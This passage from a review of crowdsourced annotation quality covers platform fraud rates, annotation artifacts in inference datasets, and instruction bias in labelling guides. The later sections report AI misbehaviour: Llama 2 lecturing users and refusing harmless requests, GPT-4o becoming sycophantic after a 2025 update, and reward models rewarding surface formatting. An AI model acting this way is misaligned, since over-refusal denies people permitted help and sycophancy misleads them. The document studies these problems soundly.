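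Douglas and colleagues used the same survey to compare five sources of participants. Participants counted as high quality if they failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and had a unique account, internet address and location. They also had to leave a sensible final comment, or none, and not describe their own data as poor.

| Source | Reward | High quality | Remembered the video | Correlation between repeated answers |
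|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | $0.96 | 68% | 83% | 0.87 |
| CloudResearch | $0.96 | 62% | 82% | 0.87 |
| Qualtrics | Cash, gift cards, air miles or coupons | 53% | 75% | 0.88 |
| Students | Course credit | 53% | 73% | 0.69 |
| Mechanical Turk | $0.96 | 26% | 52% | 0.54 |

The "high quality" column reflects more than effort. Nearly half of the Mechanical Turk participants shared a location with someone else, which suggests fraud more than haste, and many students were not counted as high quality because they had opened the survey, left and started again. Whether participants remembered the video is a better measure of attention. They chose among three descriptions, so guessing would produce 33% correct answers.

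The most useful comparison in the table is between Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch, which recruited its participants from Mechanical Turk and paid them the same $0.96, but admitted only people on its approved list and blocked suspicious locations. The share of high-quality participants was 26% on Mechanical Turk and 62% on CloudResearch. Since the payment and survey were the same, the difference comes from who took part.

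Unfiltered Mechanical Turk looks even worse in Kay's 2024 data. Kay gave 27 pairs of opposite statements to 100 people on Prolific, 100 on Connect (a newer CloudResearch platform) and 400 on Mechanical Turk, and paid each person $1.15. People who agree with one statement in a pair should tend to disagree with the other, so their answers should be negatively correlated. For "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", the correlation was −0.56 on Connect and −0.48 on Prolific, but +0.46 on Mechanical Turk, where 26 of the 27 pairs had a significant positive correlation.

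Kay then removed everyone who answered too fast, straightlined or failed the attention checks. This excluded 47% of the workers, but two-thirds of the pairs were still positively correlated. A further sample of 600 workers with high approval ratings did no better before these checks. The checks excluded 61% of them, and about a quarter of the pairs were still positively correlated afterwards.

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, argue that poor results often come from researchers using the platform badly. They were responding to a 2022 paper that found under 3% of its Mechanical Turk responses usable. Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that the 2022 paper's survey was long, dull and badly paid, and that its figures came from raw data. Kay's survey is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it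 used short, simple statements, paid about $8 an hour, and worked well on the other platforms. Kay's results are a strong reason to distrust Mechanical Turk, but they don't show that crowdworkers in general are careless.

Figures from 2026 support that distinction. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with people in a laboratory and with AI agents, and found high quality on some platforms but not on others. In one check, 98% of Prolific respondents passed a test based on a short video (cited in *Generative Gap Filling*, 2026). In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which covers 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, companies with their own panels did better on nearly every measure than marketplaces that pool participants from many suppliers. This difference was several times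 larger than the effect of automated respondents.

The participants in these platform studies weren't writing demonstrations for a chatbot, and InstructGPT's screened annotators were much closer to a filtered panel than to open Mechanical Turk. The studies show how careless workers can be when almost nobody checks their work, and how much selection can reduce that carelessness, but they don't provide a rate that applies to a modern data company.

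### What payment adds

Payment alone does not explain satisficing. Krosnick's theory covers survey respondents in general, paid or not, and most of the people who skipped the instructions in the 2013 experiment were students. The students earned course credit for taking part, however little thought they gave to it, so the experiment compared two kinds of reward and had no unrewarded group.

Payment does change the reasons for making an effort. It brings in people who have no interest in the topic, and Krosnick's theory predicts that they will take more shortcuts. It also puts a price on time. Workers who find a task too slow for what it pays often drop out or lower their quality, according to research that *A Glimpse Far into the Future* cites. On the other hand, a student who misses a trick question loses nothing, while a worker may lose the fee. Payment can therefore make people more careful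 about whatever the reviewer checks and less careful about the rest, which would explain why the same kind of worker can look diligent in one study and careless in another. (Hourly pay, piece rates and gold questions each alter this balance.)

Payment also leads people to take many surveys, which teaches them what researchers usually check. In Douglas and colleagues' survey, the median participant from Mechanical Turk reported taking 130 surveys in the past year, compared with 800 for CloudResearch participants and 3 for students.

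Needing the money does not seem to be enough to make people careless. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, the worst data came from Mechanical Turk users who called the site their main source of income but spent only a few hours a week on it. That combination is odd, and some of them may have lied about their income.

Fear of losing pay can distort answers without making workers put in less effort. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, concluded that insecure workers put compliance with the requester ahead of their honest judgment to avoid financial penalties. Their answers are still aimed at acceptance, but this isn't satisficing, since working out what a requester wants may take more effort than giving one's own view.

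The platform comparisons can't isolate the effect of payment, because participants chose their own platforms. The results fit the narrower claim that payment leads respondents to rely less on their own judgment of what is good enough and more on the reviewer's.

### Shortcuts in free writing

Almost all of this evidence comes from people choosing among fixed options. An annotator writing a demonstration can't straightline a list of ratings or contradict themselves on opposite statements, but they can save effort by writing very little, starting every answer with the same phrase, or reusing a template and changing the nouns. If they also have to invent the prompt, they can pick the easiest topic the rules allow, like the question about spicy food that so many of Louis and colleagues' crowdworkers thought of.

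Krosnick's distinction between weak and strong satisficing still applies. A weak satisficer reads the prompt and writes the first adequate answer that comes to mind, while a strong satisficer hardly reads it and pastes in something that would suit almost any prompt.

*Cascading Biases* (2022) tries to measure such shortcuts among annotators who wrote multiple-choice questions about a passage. The signs it uses are short questions, few keystrokes and little time spent, including relative to the passage's length. It also treats copying words from the passage as a way to save mental effort. The study acknowledges that these signs are imperfect, since a writer may think for several minutes and then type one short question.

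Length is an even worse guide when the writing is supposed to sound like conversation. Someone looking for a restaurant might just say "Chinese food", and a reviewer who rejected that as too short would get a less natural request. If reviewers reward answers that look thorough, writers who want to save effort may write long ones. Restating the question and offering further help at the end both add words without requiring thought about the subject.

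Checks on open text are usually easy to pass. Douglas and colleagues invited comments at the end of their survey and judged about 18% of the Mechanical Turk participants to have written something meaningless, compared with 1% or fewer elsewhere. But participants could also pass by leaving the optional comment blank. The Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* lists newer checks for pasted text, implausibly fast typing and signs of machine writing. These help establish who typed an answer, but a person who types the same three-sentence template by hand fifty times passes all of them.

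A reviewer who reads one answer at a time may not notice the template either, because each answer can be accurate, polite and long enough to accept. The repetition becomes obvious only when someone compares answers across the dataset.

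## Annotation artifacts: traces of the writer's shortcuts

If enough annotators take the same shortcut, their writing contains patterns that a program can find by counting words. An annotation artifact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people collected the data rather than from what the data should represent. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) described the best-known case. The systems it tested are long out of date, but researchers still use its method.

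### Three sentences for each caption

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. Assuming the premise is true, the label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it can't be, and neutral if it could be true or false.

Training such a system takes many pairs of sentences with correct labels. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, researchers gave crowdworkers photo captions as premises. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Each sentence therefore came with its label, and the training set had about 550,000 pairs. MultiNLI, a later dataset, used the same method with premises from several kinds of text.

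One SNLI caption reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailment, the crowdworker wrote, "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The safest way to write something true is to give less detail than the caption. The writer added up the woman and the two men, called them "people" and left out the bamboo sticks. "At least" keeps the sentence true even if there were other people not mentioned in the caption.

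The neutral sentence was "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." It repeats part of the caption and adds a motive that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. For the contradiction, the writer denied the sale: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The writer could have contradicted the caption in many other ways, such as by putting the woman alone on a beach, but adding "not" works for almost any caption and requires no new idea.

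All three sentences have the right label. The trouble starts when thousands of others follow the same recipes.

### Guessing the label without the premise

The label describes how the premise and hypothesis relate, so it shouldn't be predictable from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with fastText, a simple program that treats a sentence as a collection of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to predict the label without the premise. It was right for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

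To find out which words gave the labels away, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label, or class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) · p(class) ) ]

The numerator is the probability of finding the word and the label together, and the denominator is the probability expected if the two were unrelated. A word that is equally common under all three labels scores 0. With three equally common labels and natural logarithms, a word that occurs under only one label scores log 3, or about 1.10. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report in *HypoNLI* that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions, which gives a score of log(0.852 / 0.333), or about 0.94. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each count before computing the scores, so that a word seen only twice, both times in contradictions, would not top the list.

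| Label | Telltale words in SNLI | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | Add a detail the caption doesn't give |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the caption, or swap in something incompatible |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photographs showed dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. But none of the top five words for contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the program needed many different clues, and the writers must have used many different shortcuts.

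Length was another clue. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Some writers seem to have produced entailments just by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailments used only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three inference models, all of which were given both sentences, scored 93.4% on easy SNLI items and 72.7% on hard ones. The gap suggests that its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it could reason from one sentence to another. It was still relying on more than telltale words, since a model that used only fastText's clues would have got nearly every hard item wrong.

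Stronger models narrowed this gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues selected test items in which every telltale phrase pointed to the wrong label. RoBERTa, a model pretrained on a large amount of text, scored 75.8% on these items and 98.9% on those where the phrases pointed to the right label.

### Haste or task design

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers used these recipes to write quickly and efficiently, which would make the artifacts a product of satisficing. They inferred this from the finished sentences, without varying the pay or the time allowed, or comparing the workers with an unhurried group. They also thought the framing of the task mattered, and some of the telltale words appear in the example in SNLI's guidelines. A careful writer could have produced the same sentences, and counting the people on the loading dock, for example, takes a little thought.

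An experiment by Samuel Bowman, one of Gururangan's co-authors, and others at Google comes closer to identifying a cause. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, changed the task and drew on one pool of 19 professional annotators, about ten of whom worked on each version. In the basic version, annotators read a sentence from Wikipedia and filled three empty boxes, as for MultiNLI. Other versions gave them a whole paragraph to read, or put some text in the boxes for them to edit. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 8,500 examples from each version, with and without the premise:

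| What annotators received | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Accuracy from both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence and empty boxes | 57.9% | 84.8% |
| A paragraph and empty boxes | 48.3% | 78.3% |
| Boxes containing a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% |
| Boxes containing a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% |

Guessing would score about 33%, so copying the premise into the boxes removed most of the artifact. Copying hardly affected accuracy when the model saw both sentences, so the labels had not simply become less reliable. In the basic version, 231 of the 255 occurrences of "never" were in contradictions. Annotators who started from a copy had less need for "never" because they could contradict the premise by changing a word, as one did by turning "promote" into "demote".

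All the versions took three to four minutes per prompt, so extra time can't explain the improvement. Some of it may come from practice, because the annotators worked on the versions one after another and received feedback throughout. But even with professional annotators and feedback that warned against systematic patterns, the basic version's artifacts were about as strong as those in an equally large sample of MultiNLI (56.8%).

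This is good evidence that task design largely determines how strong the artifacts are. The annotators may still have been looking for shortcuts, since changing one word of a ready-made sentence is also a shortcut, though it leaves fewer traces. The experiment did not vary pay, so it provides no evidence about the effect of pay.

The cleaner data were also less useful for preparing a model for other tasks. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks. Its average score on those tasks was 72.2 with the basic data, 69.2 to 70.3 with the four alternatives (including one with only two labels), and 67.3 with no inference data. The researchers suggest that empty boxes encourage creativity that helps training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. Vania and Chen (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried to avoid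 writing by having a program pair sentences for annotators to label. For the same amount of annotator time, neither of their two methods produced better training data than asking people to write.

### When language models write the sentences

Haste doesn't seem to be the only cause of artifacts, because they also appear in sentences from language models, which don't get bored and aren't paid by the item. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI crowdworkers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions. They then trained BERT, an earlier relative of RoBERTa, to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. It was right for 86% to 96% of the models' sentences, compared with 72% of the human ones.

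The models' shortcuts resembled the crowdworkers'. Entailments used general words such as "person" and "outdoors", neutral hypotheses added friendships and intentions, and contradictions used negation or an incompatible activity. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, or over a fifth of them if the three labels are about equally common. When Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT only on human hypotheses, it classified GPT-4's hypotheses more accurately (88%) than human ones (72%). GPT-4 seems to have used some of the same shortcuts as people, but more consistently.

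The task alone may produce the artifacts. Anyone who has to write a true, a possible and a false sentence about a caption will tend to generalise, embellish and negate, whether they are a tired crowdworker, a careful linguist or a machine. Alternatively, the models may have learned these habits from people, either from SNLI itself or from the many other texts that crowdworkers have written. In that case, the models' sentences would not be independent evidence about the task.

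Proebsting and Poliak checked whether the models had copied SNLI. They compared human and machine sentences written for the same caption and label, and found that the words the two sentences shared made up, on average, only about a fifth of all the words in them. They also read through thousands of examples, which did not look like paraphrases either, as they report in a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025). This makes direct copying unlikely, but the models could still have learned the general recipe and applied it to any caption without repeating a sentence.

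The design of the comparison also probably made the models more repetitive than people. The models handled each caption separately, so they could not follow the advice in SNLI's guidelines against reusing a sentence. The comparison used only three models but a large pool of crowdworkers, and all three models received the same prompt. Some telltale words came from that prompt.

A better test would use a model whose developers have published all its training text. Researchers could confirm that the text contains no inference datasets, or retrain the model without them, and then give the model the instructions without the worked example. If the artifacts were just as strong, the task would be enough to produce them in any writer who knows ordinary English. If they largely disappeared, the models in the 2024 study had probably learned them from annotators. Proebsting and Poliak tried three models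 with open training data, but these could not write accurate entailments. More capable ones now exist, so the test may now be practical.

Even this would not show how much haste adds to the artifacts when people do the writing. That would require an experiment that randomly assigns time limits or pay.

### Why filtering is hard

Deleting the items whose labels can be guessed from artifacts, the obvious remedy, would remove valid examples, because an artifact doesn't make an individual item wrong. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict the caption. The problem is that "not" appears disproportionately in contradictions.

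Deleting items can also create a new artifact. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word is left in neutral and entailed sentences, and a model can learn that "no" means the label is not contradiction. Deletion also removes things a model ought to learn, such as the fact that a dog is an animal, which is partly why the word "animal" signals entailment.

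Liu and colleagues removed SNLI training items containing telltale phrases and retrained several models. Their strictest rule left only 4% of the training set. This narrowed the gap between easy and hard items for InferSent, an older model, but mainly because its score on easy items fell from 97.2% to 64.6%. Its score on hard items also fell, from 58.9% to 56.0%. A milder rule kept 44% of the data and raised the hard score to 61.5%, but lowered overall accuracy by 3.6 points.

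Another approach keeps every item but changes how much each one counts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, weight each item by 1 / P(label | hypothesis), where a classifier that sees only the hypothesis estimates the probability. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the item's weight is about 1.1; at 0.1, the weight is 10. Surprising items therefore count about nine times as much as predictable ones. (In practice, Zhang and colleagues soften the weights, because small errors in low probabilities would otherwise have huge effects.)

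Zhang and colleagues tested the reweighting method on JOCI, a dataset in which a program generated the hypotheses and people only judged them. Clues learned from MultiNLI were slightly misleading on JOCI. With one setting, reweighting raised a MultiNLI-trained model's accuracy on JOCI from 41.2% to 48.6%, but lowered it on one of MultiNLI's test sets from 76.2% to 66.7%. Which result matters more depends on which dataset is closer to ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the pattern is a distortion or partly natural, since people do often contradict each other with "no".

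*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A simple classifier using six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words, picked out correct answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no". Removing the 314 most revealing of the 790 answer pairs lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%.

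Namjoo and colleagues tested whether pruning helped by writing new test pairs, with a model's help, in which the surface clues pointed to the false answer. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 scored 26.7% on these pairs after training on the full TruthfulQA, and 45.0% after training on the pruned version. They stress that a low score on their audit indicates only that little leaks through those six features, and that other clues may remain.

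Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, show how many shortcuts a filter can miss. They used a program and fixed templates to write multiple-choice questions about short video clips, then deleted every question that a model could answer without the video in all three attempts. On the remaining test questions, the model's accuracy from the text alone was 19.3%, below chance. After fine-tuning on the filtered training questions, it was 49.8%. The filter had removed the clues that the model could already use, and fine-tuning taught it to use others. On a differently written test, its accuracy without the video rose by 17 points, but its accuracy with the video did not improve.

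*SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two large models scored only 21% to 29% when given the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence against artifacts if the models were first trained on the dataset's hypotheses. Otherwise, it mainly shows that the models had not already learned any clues the hypotheses contain.

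Some methods leave the clue in the data and change the training instead. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment with reviews in which any mention of a restaurant's ambiance went with a higher rating. The researchers added an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to rate such reviews higher. In the test reviews, mentions of ambiance went with lower ratings, and the model trained with this instruction did much better than one trained without it. To use this method, someone must first notice the clue, which is often the difficult part.

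### Instruction data and demonstrations since 2025

Demonstrations for a chatbot have no label to guess, so the hypothesis-only test doesn't apply to them directly. In an inference dataset, "nobody" lets a classifier predict the label without using the premise, whereas a chatbot learns to reproduce the stock openings and habitual lengths in its demonstrations. The nearest equivalent of the test would be to train a classifier to tell paid answers from answers the same people had written outside work, but developers rarely have the second kind.

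Artifacts in the instructions are easier to study. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 2 on facts, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. Three sizes of the model completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly when the pattern matched the kind of fact, but only 40% to 51% when the pattern came from another kind. Replacing key words with their opposites should have changed the answer, but it made little difference as long as the pattern stayed the same.

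Shaib and colleagues built that dataset to contain the artifact, so it shows what a model can learn but not how often this happens. They also tested models on part of FlanV2, a real collection of instruction data that puts older datasets into templates. On questions from one of those datasets, an extension of SNLI, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 61% to 46% when the questions were in templates from a different task. The accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model, fell only from 84% to 81%. These patterns come from the people who wrote the templates rather than from hurried annotators.

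Human writing can still be more varied than model writing. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) compared instructions for robots with two general instruction datasets. The human-written instructions in OASST2 were considerably more diverse than the robot instructions, while the model-written instructions in the other dataset showed limited diversity.

Artifacts can damage a model's written reasoning as well as its final answers. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason about what characters in stories believe, using a dataset whose questions often had a shortcut to the answer. Another model graded the logic of its written reasoning, and the grade fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10.

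Comparisons between answers are labelled with the answer that won, and researchers have found clues to that label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that in RewardBench, a test for reward models, the preferred answers to maths problems put the result in a box, whereas the rejected ones put it after a heading. A reward model could therefore choose correctly without checking the maths. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases of reward models, including a preference for padded answers, to artifacts in their training data.

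Some developers now check for such patterns routinely. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots already in public use, compares preferred and rejected answers for length, formatting, number of emojis and phrases such as "I feel like". This is meant to catch a habit before training starts to reward it. Like the six features for TruthfulQA, these checks cover only the habits that someone chose to measure.

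## Instruction bias: patterns that come from the task's author

A habit that runs through a dataset may come from one prolific annotator or from the requester (the researcher or company that set the task). A developer can dilute one annotator's habits by hiring more people, but this does not dilute patterns that come from the instructions, because the new annotators read the same ones.

### The annotator's own habits

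*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for annotators' personal habits in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (on science) and CommonsenseQA. A small group of annotators wrote most of each dataset, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

When the researchers added the writer's ID to every item, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, which could be chance. BERT could often identify an item's writer, too. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 for the top five in MultiNLI.

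Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on writers whose work it had never seen. For five small groups of OpenBookQA annotators, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. The other two datasets gave mixed results. To check whether some annotators simply wrote harder questions, the researchers also moved 10% to 30% of a prolific annotator's items into the training set. Accuracy on that person's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the earlier errors came from BERT's lack of training on that writer, not from inherently hard items. In MultiNLI, which had 380 writers and 400,000 items, accuracy barely changed.

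Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on examples from annotators who contributed nothing to the training data. This exposes personal habits, but it misses habits that all the annotators picked up from the same instructions.

### Copying the examples

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such shared habits in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. Requesters had shown the annotators about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers read the examples and picked out the most frequent pattern of two or more words, merging close variants. On average, this pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples, and in 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items that annotators then wrote.

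Quoref is a dataset that tests whether a system can work out which expressions in a passage refer to the same person or thing. Four of the 11 examples in its instructions (36%) use "What is the name" or a close variant, such as "What was the full name". Annotators used this pattern even more often, in 57% of training questions and 60% of test questions, although other questions, such as where a character's sister lived, could test the same skill.

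This overlap alone doesn't prove that the annotators copied, because the task itself may call for certain wording. In four of the datasets, the dominant pattern is only "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin. In MultiRC, only one of the seven examples fits the pattern, and it is unlikely to have produced the roughly 40% of items that also fit. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. They contrast "What is" in one dataset with the pattern in HotpotQA, but their definition of the HotpotQA pattern also includes plain "what is".

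Their best evidence comes from a small check in which they asked NLP (natural language processing) graduate students to write questions for Quoref and for the event-duration part of MC-TACO, a dataset about time. They used two versions of the instructions, one with the original examples and one with no examples.

| Share of questions with the pattern | "How long" (MC-TACO) | "What is the name" (Quoref) |
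|---|---|---|
| Examples in the instructions | 100% | 36% |
| Published test set | 88% | 60% |
| Students shown the examples | 68% | 32% |
| Students shown no examples | 38% | 8% |

This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper because the researchers changed the instructions but kept the task the same. Without the examples, students wrote a quarter as many "name" questions. If the task were responsible for those questions, the number should have stayed about the same. "How long" questions fell less, so the task seems to account for part of that pattern. The questions also became more varied, with 10 and 9 distinct patterns for the two tasks instead of 4 and 5.

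Only ten students took part, each writing five questions per task. The percentages fit 50 questions for each version, which suggests that all ten students wrote questions for both. If so, the order of the versions could have affected the result. The students also copied less than the crowdworkers. Reusing an example saves effort, so pay or long sessions may explain some of the difference, but the two groups differed in too many ways to tell.

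More examples don't necessarily solve the problem. Parmar and colleagues found that there were relatively many examples in the datasets where annotators amplified the pattern. They recommend more varied examples, perhaps by showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of earlier submissions.

### What models learned from the patterns

Parmar and colleagues also trained two kinds of language model, T5 and BART, in two sizes each. They compared F1 scores (here, out of 100) on test items with and without the dominant pattern. These are averages over the six datasets that they tested at both sizes, with the score on pattern items first:

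| Model | Trained on pattern items only | Trained on all items |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 52.6 / 44.0 | 53.2 / 48.0 |
| T5-large | 54.5 / 50.0 | 54.8 / 53.4 |
| BART-base | 46.6 / 33.6 | 46.9 / 42.0 |
| BART-large | 49.2 / 38.3 | 47.0 / 42.1 |

The paper concludes that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias. The T5 results clearly support this, but BART's gap after training on all items was the same at both sizes. Some of the remaining gap may also exist because questions outside the pattern are harder, not because of bias.

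The largest gap was in DROP, a dataset about reasoning with numbers. A specialised model trained only on questions such as "How many field goals" scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on all others. When its training also included the other questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The model had scored poorly on the other questions because its training lacked variety, and adding a large minority of different questions was enough to fix this.

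These results are from 2022, and T5-large has 770 million parameters, compared with 400 billion for Llama 4 Maverick. In newer tests by Shaib and colleagues, unfamiliar templates also reduced accuracy much less for Maverick than for the smaller OLMo 2. But accuracy on unusual wording is separate from what a chatbot writes, and fine-tuning teaches a model of any size to copy a phrase that recurs throughout the demonstrations.

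A larger model also can't easily recover what the instructions led people to leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies this problem in image captions. The COCO dataset's instructions to crowdworkers restricted remarks about time, and its captions contain more counting and more spatial language than those in LAION, which come from the web. The study suggests that annotators who couldn't discuss time looked more closely at the objects. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this is only a correlation, but the researchers also ran a user study that used new instructions to reduce such omissions.

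### Style guides for chatbots

Quoref's designers presumably didn't want most of its questions to ask for a name. Chatbot developers, by contrast, often choose a writing style on purpose, and they can reverse that choice, as Meta did between 2023 and 2025.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta added instructions before some prompts, then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the instructions. One instruction was that, when in doubt, it is better to "point out what is problematic with the human's question" than to say "I don't know". Others gave a template for answering unsafe requests: deal with any immediate danger, refuse and cite the policy, suggest legal alternatives, and invite further questions. A model wrote these answers, but people at Meta, and in some cases earlier researchers, had decided how the answers should sound.

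Llama 2 sometimes lectured people who had asked for nothing harmful. Meta's researchers told a version trained on all of the safety data to play a woman who calls pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invited her out for a slice. The model declined and added that it was inappropriate to use such language about something other people might enjoy. It also refused to explain how to make "a bomb drink" for a party. On harmless prompts containing words like "bomb", false refusals rose from 15% to 27% as the researchers added safety data. They varied the amount of data but not the wording of the instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the lecturing came from the template.

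By April 2025, Meta wanted the opposite. In its description of Llama 4, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta says it modified its safety answers "to follow tone guidelines" and aimed to remove "preachy and overly moralizing language". Its suggested system prompt for the model bans phrases such as "it's important to" and "Remember…". Ordinary people hadn't changed how they talk in those two years, so the new style came from the requester's change of mind.

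Annotators now receive similar rules. *Project Omni*, a labelling guide that doesn't name the client, tells them to chat with an AI character, choose between two answers to each message and mark any answer that is "preachy" or "templated". They must send at least two messages outside the character's expertise and at least two meant to trip it up, while keeping the conversation flowing.

A single pair of answers illustrates preachiness. Both respond to an active person who is thinking of getting a dog. The preachy answer begins "If you are absolutely sure that's the pet you want" and lists four breeds. The preferred answer begins "Having a dog is a wonderful experience!" and lists the same four. These openings differ in enthusiasm at least as much as in preachiness, so an annotator could learn from them to mark down lectures, or to reward cheerful approval of whatever the user has in mind.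 Parmar and colleagues' check suggests that people pick up the incidental features of an example, though their students were writing questions rather than choosing between answers.

The guide's example of fluent English that sounds "natural and human-like" begins "While navigating the complexities of machine learning algorithms" and goes on to a "paradigmatic shift towards explainable AI". According to the guide, it gets the top rating because it sounds like a human expert. Few people talk that way, although some experts write like it, and an annotator who followed the example would reward answers that sound like a press release.

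*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real requests from ChatGPT users, summarise what each user wanted, and rate and critique several of the model's answers. Using real requests removes the problem of invented prompts, but a guide still sets the standard for a good answer. One leaked guide calls for a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style, and the internal documents show contractors training the model to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

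Warmth and accuracy may conflict. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports on five models that researchers adapted to sound warmer. Most models call the claim that coughing prevents heart attacks a hoax, whereas a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". The researchers trained for warmth directly, so a line about warmth in a labelling guide may have a much weaker effect, but a rule about tone can still change the content of an answer.

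### When following the guide is the purpose

Whether a guide distorts the data depends on what the data are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which records annotators' own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out by the requester. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. An annotator who labels by personal opinion instead of the company's policy is making a mistake.

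Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for annotators who gave their personal feelings, 0.78 for those with detailed guidelines, and 0.15 for a control group with only a short definition of hate speech. It therefore took detailed guidelines, not just a short definition, to make people set their own views aside.

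High agreement among annotators who follow a guide is therefore poor evidence of a shared opinion. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators judged 3,000 chatbot answers by prescriptive guidelines, and all three agreed on 92% of them. That is a good result for a safety test with a fixed standard, but it doesn't measure how many members of the public would call the same answers unsafe.

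A developer that wants a chatbot that doesn't preach needs annotators to follow its guide, at least on the view that annotators should stand in for the designers. Unguided reactions aren't always a better standard. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's own guidelines prohibit. OpenAI partly attributed this to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In that case, users' spontaneous approval helped pull the model away from a written rule that was right.

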